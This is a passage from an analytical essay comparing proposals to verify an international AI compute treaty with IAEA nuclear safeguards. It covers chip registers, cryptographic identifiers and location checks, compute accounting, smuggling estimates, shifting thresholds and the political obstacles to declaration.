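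Travel might cost more than the checks. If the 100,000 chips were spread evenly over 40 data centres, a random sample would include about seven or eight chips at each, so inspectors would have to visit all 40. They could travel less by checking 30 chips at each of ten randomly chosen centres. But if all the missing chips belonged to one centre, the inspectors would have only a 25% chance of visiting it. Scher and Thiergart suggest moving AI chips into fewer buildings, without changing who owns or uses them.

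A sample drawn from the register can reveal only that listed chips are missing. To look for unlisted ones, inspectors would also have to pick chips on the data centre's floor and look them up in the register. To detect chips in an undeclared building, they would need the manufacturers' records. If the factories had shipped 110,000 chips to a country with 100,000 in its register, and the accounts showed no exports or scrap, someone would have to explain the other 10,000.

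### Identifiers and location checks

Chip accounts need identifiers that are hard to remove or copy. A printed serial number is enough to list a chip, but for stronger proof, the manufacturer can store a secret key inside it. An inspector's computer sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the computer checks the signature with a matching public key. Because the number is new each time, an old reply would not pass. The IAEA also uses public keys to check signatures on pictures from its newer cameras.

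Some AI chips, including the H100, already contain such a key. Scher and Thiergart doubt that it is secure enough for a treaty, because the chips do not seem to have been tested extremely rigorously and a government might spend billions of dollars trying to defeat the system. Baker and colleagues found that the security features of high-performance chips have a mixed record at best, and that researchers with small budgets have broken several.

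The same key could support location checks from a distance. Servers in known places would send the chip a challenge and time its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a thousandth of a second. If the reply came back after four thousandths of a second, the signal spent at most half that time on each leg:

**300 km × 4 ÷ 2 = 600 km**

The chip could therefore be no more than 600 km from the server. Slow equipment or an indirect cable would make the chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. Using several servers could narrow the area. The check might confirm that a chip was still in the right country, but could not distinguish between two neighbouring buildings. Owners might like this imprecision if they did not want to reveal an exact address.

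In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that sufficiently secure location checks built into new chips were at least two years away. An alternative is to attach a small security processor to existing chips and enclose both in a case that disables the chip if anyone opens it. They thought this might take one to two years to develop and about another year to manufacture and install. The installers would first have to find the chips, so this approach would depend on an existing, working register of chips.

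### Who would declare and who would inspect

Many later proposals draw on two papers from 2023. One, by Yonadav Shavit, covers how to check large training runs by monitoring the chips that perform them. In one of its ideas, as Belfield describes it, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late reply suggests that a chip may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the work it is doing.

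The other, Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, looked at how inspectors worked in nuclear arms control. Baker and his later co-authors cite it for precautions such as having the host's staff accompany inspectors and reading instruments on site instead of sending the data away. The IAEA has since moved towards remote collection, so a chip agreement that kept all data on site would need more visits.

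The later proposals differ in who would report and who would check.

| Proposal | Who declares | Who checks | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Organisations that own or use large amounts of compute | A government body or a third party | Thousands of chips for several months |
| Scher and Thiergart | Governments, using a register of owners and locations | International inspectors | Left to the agreement |
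| Scher and colleagues | Chip owners, under mandatory reporting | A coalition led by the United States and China | More than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, in one place |
| Belfield | AI companies and data-centre owners | National regulators and auditors, monitored by an international agency | 10²⁶ operations, rising over time |

Scher and Thiergart describe the scheme closest to nuclear accounting. Each government would report the data centres that house AI chips, count the chips and keep an up-to-date register. Inspectors would visit the declared sites and look for a random sample of the registered chips. If visits were too infrequent to detect a removal in time, cameras and exit controls would monitor the sites between visits. The scheme would track chips from the factory onwards rather than rely on searching for secret data centres, because AI chips are hard to tell apart from other computers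 at a distance.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has much lower thresholds. The institute's researchers believe that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction, and they want to prevent its development until it is safe. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Any group of more than 16 H100s, or chips of equal power, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at the speed assumed earlier, would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

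To find existing chips, the coalition would combine mandatory reporting with intelligence work, data on power consumption, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. The coalition would need far more inspection than under Baker and colleagues' threshold. In the invented register, finding 16 missing chips takes 17,100 checks. According to the draft, governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

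Belfield would start with national regulation and add international checks in stages. Companies would notify their government before a large training run. Auditors of the biggest data centres would receive anonymised reports of use, which inspectors could compare with what they found on site. An International AI Agency would monitor the national systems. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. This would give governments a reason to join, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does by offering its members access to civilian nuclear technology. The incentive would be weaker for a country that could make its own chips.

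*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible equivalents for AI. The counterpart of the physical inventory listing would be a confidential "Hardware Inventory Report" covering a data centre's chips, other processors, memory, storage, network equipment and cooling systems. Krawec considers the report sound in principle but rates its feasibility as low, because there is no central body to require companies to submit one. Krawec rates a public database of news, company announcements and other open sources as more feasible, since researchers could set it up without anyone's permission.

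Scher and Thiergart, by contrast, rate a chip register as highly feasible and possible within a year. They disagree with Krawec mostly about politics, as neither side sees a serious technical obstacle to keeping the list. Scher and Thiergart's estimate assumes that the major powers have already decided to cooperate, while Krawec asks what could happen under present institutions.

A government might also fear that an enemy would use the list to choose targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But Iran's case is a reason not to rely too much on that precedent. Iran objected to revealing the location of its uranium after two rounds of air strikes, and a country that expected attacks on its data centres might object for the same reason.

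### Accounting for what the chips did

A complete stocktake shows that the chips are in the data centre, but someone could still be using them for a prohibited training run. Baker and colleagues adapted a framework from the IAEA and divided the problem into four checks:

- whether the declared work really took place as described
- whether that work complies with the rules
- whether known data centres did other work that nobody declared
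- whether large groups of chips exist outside the declared data centres

A chip's owner would declare its use in much more detail than its location. The declaration would include model weights, training data and code, which are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues would therefore put them on a secure computer that could report little more than whether the work followed the rules.

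To check a declared training run, inspectors could repeat randomly chosen parts of it and see whether they got nearly the same results. The inspectors' side would supply and operate the computers, and the company would control what information left the room. This division of control would partly address Lyman's objection to the shared laboratory at Rokkasho.

Compute accounting tests whether declared work explains all the time the chips were running. In one version, inspectors count the hours during which chips were active and compare them with the hours the declared work should have needed. Suppose 10,000 chips run continuously for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. The operator declares a training run of 2.16 × 10²⁵ operations. Each chip has a peak speed of 7.2 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, and the inspectors assume that well-written software reaches half of it:

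**2.16 × 10²⁵ ÷ (7.2 × 10¹⁸ × 0.5) = 6 million chip-hours**

That leaves 1.2 million chip-hours, a sixth of the total, in which the chips could have performed another 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations. But if the operator's software reached only 42% of peak speed, the declared run would explain all the hours. According to Baker and colleagues, chips run at less than 1% to about 90% of their peak.

Accounting for chip use has the same weakness as accounting for material at a bulk plant, because part of it relies on estimates. Inspectors can count the chips exactly but can only estimate how much work the chips did, and honest operators with slow software would set off false alarms. Inspectors could reduce the error by studying similar work elsewhere or by helping the operator make its software more efficient. Baker and colleagues expect methods based on external measurements to remain imprecise and consider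 them best suited to agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared use.

Inspectors could also estimate how many operations each chip has performed by measuring the electricity it uses and multiplying that by the operations it performs per unit of energy, although this ratio changes with the type of work, the temperature and the chip's age. Or they could compare the pattern of power use over time with the pattern the declared work should produce.

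Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: security features inside the chips, devices that record data passing between chips, sensors for quantities such as power, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The last three need no new hardware. Many people would know about a large violation, since OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting staff at Microsoft, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. These teams could shrink as AI takes over more of the work.

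Scher and Thiergart favour a simpler check for data centres that promise only to run finished models. Chips training a model together must exchange large amounts of data, while a model answering questions in text sends out very little. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but restrict their connection to the rest of the data centre. They would need physical access to check the cables, but not access to the company's code. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing equipment would probably be enough.

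### What is ready

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 proposed mechanisms and rates each as deployable now, near-term, in need of research, or speculative. The table combines some of these ratings with estimates Scher and Thiergart made in 2024.

| Mechanism | What it could show | Stated readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Register with physical inspections | Who has each chip and where | Less than a year |
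| Cloud providers' billing records | How many chip-hours each customer used | Deployable now |
| Electricity use of a whole site | That a large group of chips is probably running | Deployable now |
| Software that recognises types of work | Whether chips are training a model | Deployable now if the operator cooperates |
| Location check by an added processor | Roughly where a chip is | One to two years to develop, then about a year to produce and fit |
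| Location check built into new chips | Roughly where a chip is | At least two years |
| Meter inside the chip | How many operations it performed | Needs research |

The mechanisms that are ready now mostly depend on a cooperative operator. Software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic, but Ansari found no systematic test of how it performs against deliberate deception. A cloud provider's billing records cover only its own data centres. Electricity use can reveal a large computing site but cannot by itself distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari knew of no published study of how often this method would give false alarms.

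A meter inside the chip would come closest to measuring use directly. One design puts 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, with fewer than 40,000 transistors each. Together they would need at most 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Each block would have a usage allowance that ran down as the chip worked. The H100 already has counters for its operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat.

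Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to fully develop such features, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. Over those five and a half to eight years, chip manufacturing may spread to more companies and countries, which would make it harder to put a meter in every new chip.

The mechanisms a treaty would need most are therefore the least developed. But Ansari argues that they only need to show evidence of tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, and don't have to be impossible to defeat. Inspectors would still have to visit the chips to check for that evidence.

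## Where chips differ from fissile material

Chips differ from fissile material in ways that would remain even if every chip contained a perfect meter. Some of these differences make accounting easier. A few companies own most of the chips, the chips wear out within years, and a large group of them needs a power supply that outsiders can often see. Other differences make accounting harder. No government registered the chips as companies sold them, smugglers have already moved many of them, and someone can break a rule with a chip without removing it from its rack. How much these problems matter depends on the rule, and above all on how many chips it takes to break it.

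### The starting inventory

Much of the public evidence about the number of AI chips comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates sales from companies' revenues, prices and analysts' reports. It counts in H100-equivalents, so a chip 2.3 times as fast as Nvidia's H100 counts as 2.3. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the sales figures behind such totals could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5.

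Outsiders know more about who owns AI chips than about where they are. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Nvidia made most of the rest. Epoch AI knows of no full breakdown by owner for roughly a quarter of Nvidia's total, and dozens of smaller cloud companies may hold much of that quarter. As for location, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites in September 2026, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

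A real stocktake would also have to include chips in warehouses and half-built servers. Nvidia alone held $21 billion of unsold or undelivered stock at the end of 2025.

Small omissions would matter. If governments declared 99% of the stock, the missing 1% would be 200,000 H100-equivalents. If these chips could all work together at the speed assumed earlier, they would finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about six days.

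Gaps in a register of AI chips matter less over time because chips last only several years and the stock is growing quickly, whereas plutonium's main isotope has a half-life of about 24,000 years. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. A register that listed only chips delivered from January 2025 would therefore have covered about two-thirds of that computing power by the end of the year. Scher and Thiergart would have owners report the chips they already have and monitors at the factories record new ones.

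But the older chips could still be dangerous even as a smaller share of the total. A third of 20 million is nearly 7 million H100-equivalents, which together could perform 10²⁶ operations in about four hours. Waiting for them to wear out works only if the rule applies to the largest projects of the day, which grow as the total stock of chips grows.

### Chips that have already gone missing

American export controls are the closest thing to a trial of chip tracking. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

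The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling escapes notice. Epoch AI added up public allegations covering about 282,000 H100-equivalents and assumed that investigators and journalists detect between 10% and 80% of the total. Its central guess of 25% draws on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud. A separate calculation, based on the number of dealers in China and how much they sell, gave a somewhat higher figure. For 2024 alone, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had given a median estimate of about 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

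Two unproven cases make up almost nine-tenths of the allegations Epoch AI counted. One concerns the server maker Supermicro. On 19 March 2026, American prosecutors unsealed an indictment of three people connected to the company, according to FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the three routed $2.5 billion of servers towards China through a company in Southeast Asia. Epoch AI notes that the indictment gives a figure for servers that reached China only for April and May 2025, $510 million, but that prosecutors also allege most of the servers the Southeast Asian company ordered ended up there. Fortune (2026) reports that Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, has pleaded not guilty and that prosecutors have not charged Supermicro itself.

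The other case closely resembles nuclear accounting. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. In safeguards terms, the book inventory exceeded the physical inventory by about 50,000 GPUs, more than a third of the book total. The comparison cannot show where the chips went, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none reached China. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit trade, adds that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have Chinese ties.

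Customs records show something like an unmatched transfer. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The researchers consider this consistent with smuggling worth more than $3 billion. Honest mistakes can also cause mismatches, as they do in the IAEA's records, but a discrepancy this large would justify an inquiry.

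Advocates of chip tracking can fairly reply that the export controls failed when there was no accounting system to support them. Ansari points out that export controls depend on somebody being able to check who uses a chip after its sale and notice when it passes through a third country, but provide no means of doing either. Reselling a controlled chip is also legal inside China, so the Chinese government has no reason to report it. If China joined an agreement, it would have to report these resales and declare hundreds of thousands of chips that the United States considers stolen from its control system. It might want a promise that declaring them would carry no penalty.

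Some American legislators want technical checks instead. The Chip Security Act, which they introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before they can be exported. This would address smuggling, but it would not create the register that an international agreement needs, because it would leave out chips that stay in the United States.

### Forbidden work in a registered rack

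Making a bomb from stored plutonium requires taking it out of storage, so an inspector who finds every can in place and full has learned most of what matters. But chips can be misused without being moved, and an inspector could account for every one of them and still miss a serious violation.

The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives of training data, used Nvidia chips in data centres there to build AI models, and planned to take the models home. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was verifying the report (Fortune, 2025). If the report is right, no chip crossed a border or left its rack. American rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips abroad, subject to restrictions on how they use them and checks against sanctions lists.

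The leading American developers also commonly rent chips. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly use chips owned by cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

One response is to have cloud companies keep the second set of records. Ansari describes a proposal in which each provider adds up a customer's chip-hours and raises a warning at a set fraction of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. At the speed assumed earlier, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations equals about 28 million chip-hours, so a provider might raise a warning at 14 million. A customer who split the work equally between four providers would use only 7 million at each and trigger no warning. To detect this, the providers would have to pool their figures, which would require identifying customers reliably and trusting someone with the combined list.

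Splitting a training run between providers makes it less efficient, because the chips have to exchange data over longer distances. But Scher and Thiergart expect this penalty to shrink. They warn that groups of around 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run, and that a government trying to hide one would have good reason to spread it out.

A completed violation is also harder to reverse with chips. If inspectors discover that plutonium is missing, the state can still return it, but once someone has copied a trained model, confiscating the chips does not remove the copies. Early detection is therefore even more valuable for chips than for plutonium, for which the IAEA already sets time limits on detection. Scher and Thiergart propose securing the model as well as the chips, so that its weights cannot leave the data centre. This would help with a declared data centre but would not protect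 against a hidden one.

None of this affects a rule about possession alone. Inspectors need only a count and a location to check compliance with a ban on sending chips to a certain country, or on keeping more than 16 of them outside a monitored building. If the rule is that a developer must test a model before releasing it, they need evidence of what the chips did.

### A threshold that moves both ways

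The computation needed for a given AI capability falls by half every year or two, because researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train models. The amount of plutonium a bomb needs does not fall at that rate. The IAEA has used 8 kg as its significant quantity of plutonium for decades, though critics call it too high.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes limits on training runs but accepts that algorithmic progress would soon make any fixed limit outdated. It cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of roughly 5 to 14 months. The table applies these rates to a run that today takes 10,000 chips 116 days, or about 10²⁶ operations.

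| Halving time | Reduction after one year | Reduction after three years | Chips needed for the same result in 116 days, after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 147 times | 68 |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 23 times | 440 |
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 5.9 times | 1,700 |

Inspectors would still be looking for a sizeable computer room at the slow end of the range, but only a few racks at the fast end. These figures assume that a past trend continues. Ho and colleagues also measured performance by how well models predict text, so the rate for any particular dangerous skill could be quite different.

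Ansari cites an estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months. At that rate, they would use 64 times as much in three years. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and some researchers already want to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ so that it again covers only the leading models.

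Because of these two trends, a single threshold in a treaty cannot for long serve both to watch the few most advanced developers and to keep one particular capability out of reach. Watching those developers requires raising the threshold over time, which lets the accounts leave out more and more small owners. Keeping the capability out of reach requires lowering it, so the accounts have to include more small owners every year.

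Al Ramiah and colleagues would have a panel of experts set broad tests of ability and regularly revise the limit, adjusting it whenever a model reached a known score with less computation than before. They think such tests are good enough for adjusting the limit, but they don't trust them to decide directly whether a model is dangerous, because a test can miss a danger nobody has thought of. They also recommend a wide safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

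The AI Act sets a precedent for quick revisions by letting the European Commission change its threshold without the full legislative process. Rival governments would find this harder to accept, because lowering the limit changes who has to admit inspectors. If it fell from 10,000 chips to 440, hundreds of new sites might need an initial declaration and a first inspection. Inspectors could need a year to catch up with a change that the panel could announce in a day.

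### Power instead of radiation

Uranium and plutonium give off radiation that identifies them, and a few particles collected on a cloth can reveal years later that someone processed them. A training run leaves no comparable trace. Once staff have wiped the disks and moved the chips out, an inspector can rely only on records and witnesses.

While running, however, the chips need electricity and cooling. CoreWeave, a large American cloud company, added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts of computing capacity in 2024, or about 1.47 kilowatts per GPU. Epoch AI thinks nearly all of them were H100s or the similar H200s. The table applies the per-GPU figure to groups of different sizes.

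| H100s | Power for the computing equipment | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 24 kilowatts | About 200 years |
| 1,000 | 1.5 megawatts | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 15 megawatts | 116 days |
| 100,000 | 147 megawatts | 12 days |

The largest sites are easy to detect. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, at 1,246 megawatts and almost 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Researchers can also study sites in China. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, or roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents.

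The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite images as one method among several. The images provide an independent check on building permits and company announcements, which can be incomplete. But most of the sites researchers have mapped so far belong to companies that were not trying to hide them, so this success is weak evidence that researchers would find one that was being hidden. An owner can also hide a site's purpose while leaving the building in open view, as Iraq did with its enrichment plant at Tarmiya.

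Newer chips are easier to hide because they use less power for the same amount of computing. Colossus 2 uses about 0.84 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, little more than half what CoreWeave's chips needed in 2024. At that rate, 10,000 H100-equivalents would draw 8.4 megawatts. Falling compute requirements would further reduce the power needed for a given capability.

If monitors tracked chips from the factory, as Scher and Thiergart propose, they would use power consumption mainly to check the register. If a country had declared no AI chips in a province and satellites found a new site there with a large substation and rows of cooling units, inspectors would know where to ask questions. This safeguard looks useful for a threshold of 10,000 chips but is close to useless for a threshold of 16, because 16 chips would draw only about as much power as a dozen electric heaters.

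### Five large owners and a long tail

Chips far outnumber nuclear facilities, but the inspection workload would depend more on the number of sites than the number of chips, because inspectors could check many chips in one visit. The 86 sites that Epoch AI had mapped by September 2026 held nearly half of the world's AI compute. By comparison, the IAEA already visits more than 1,400 places a year.

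The concentration also means that a handful of companies could supply most of a first declaration. The other 29% would take more effort, and the allegations suggest that most of the smuggling happens there. Epoch AI's researchers assume that the largest buyers have not diverted their chips to China, and that most smuggled chips pass through server assemblers or smaller Asian cloud companies.

Even large owners seldom disclose how many Nvidia chips they buy. Meta was an exception in January 2024, when it announced that it aimed to have computing power equal to 600,000 of them by the end of the year, but it never confirmed whether it had reached the goal. Ownership can also be hard to determine. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that outside investors own part of some data centres, and that a company may pledge its chips as security for a loan. An agreement would have to specify which of these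 parties must report.

Nuclear plants also have trade secrets, and states accepted safeguards only after the IAEA promised to protect them. A confidential count of chips requires less disclosure than a description of a centrifuge hall. Disclosing how the chips are used is harder to agree to, because the evidence includes the AI models themselves.

Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, ask who would verify, how they would keep the information secure, and whether a government could legally demand it. They recall that in 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple unlock a suspected terrorist's iPhone. The bureau got into the phone with outside help before a court ruled on whether the government could compel Apple to help.

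They propose limiting what a chip may report, for example to whether a run has passed the threshold, or to snapshots of the model's weights. Reporting whether a run has passed the threshold discloses little, but the weights are what a rival would most like to steal. The secure computer that Baker and colleagues propose for such material would help, but many of the technologies they rely on have yet to be built or tested against serious attackers.

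Bernabei and colleagues are more hopeful about the companies' attitude. The largest American developers had made voluntary safety commitments by 2024, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the US Senate that America should lead in creating an international body to verify compute. However, it is much easier for a company to support such a body in a hearing than to admit its inspectors.

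### Governments that would have to declare

The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require full accounting of the weapons programmes of the five recognised nuclear powers. An agreement on AI could hardly exempt the United States and China in the same way, because American companies own most of the chips and China is the United States' main competitor. These two governments would have to accept inspections first, even though they have the most to hide.

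The concentration of chips also helps. Scher and Thiergart argue that the fewer countries hold large numbers of chips, the fewer have to join before the system is worth having, and they consider export controls useful for this reason. Countries affected by the controls may disagree. After President Biden's 2023 order on AI, France's AI Commission complained that the order's provisions reinforced American dominance by slowing development elsewhere, and Bernabei and colleagues expect newer AI powers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to be wary as well.

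The laws so far fall far short of chip accounting. Biden's order required reports on computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second (about 50,000 H100s at peak speed), but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act relies on developers' self-reported figures. Ansari found in April 2026 that neither had set up an independent technical way to check such figures, and that the international proposals were still conceptual or in early negotiation.

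Negotiations could be slow. Bernabei and colleagues count eleven years from the first American proposal for international control of nuclear material, in 1946, to the IAEA's Statute taking effect. They conclude that the main obstacle for AI is political, not technological. That is reasonable for a chip register, which needs little new technology, but too optimistic for checking how chips are used, because Scher and Thiergart found that most methods for doing this would need years of research.

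A declaration of large commercial data centres would reveal few new targets to an enemy, though governments might worry about this as Iran does about its uranium. Epoch AI already publishes the location and estimated power of the biggest ones, and an attacker with satellites could find most of the others. Secrecy about location also protects chips much less than uranium, because a state can move cylinders of uranium into a tunnel overnight, while 100,000 chips need about 150 megawatts wherever they run.

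The objection is stronger for smaller or military sites that nobody has mapped. Location checks that show only the country or region would be enough for an export rule and would not reveal the site's address. They would not be enough for a rule about how chips are used if inspectors had to enter the building. A government that expected a war could refuse them entry for the same reason Iran has given.
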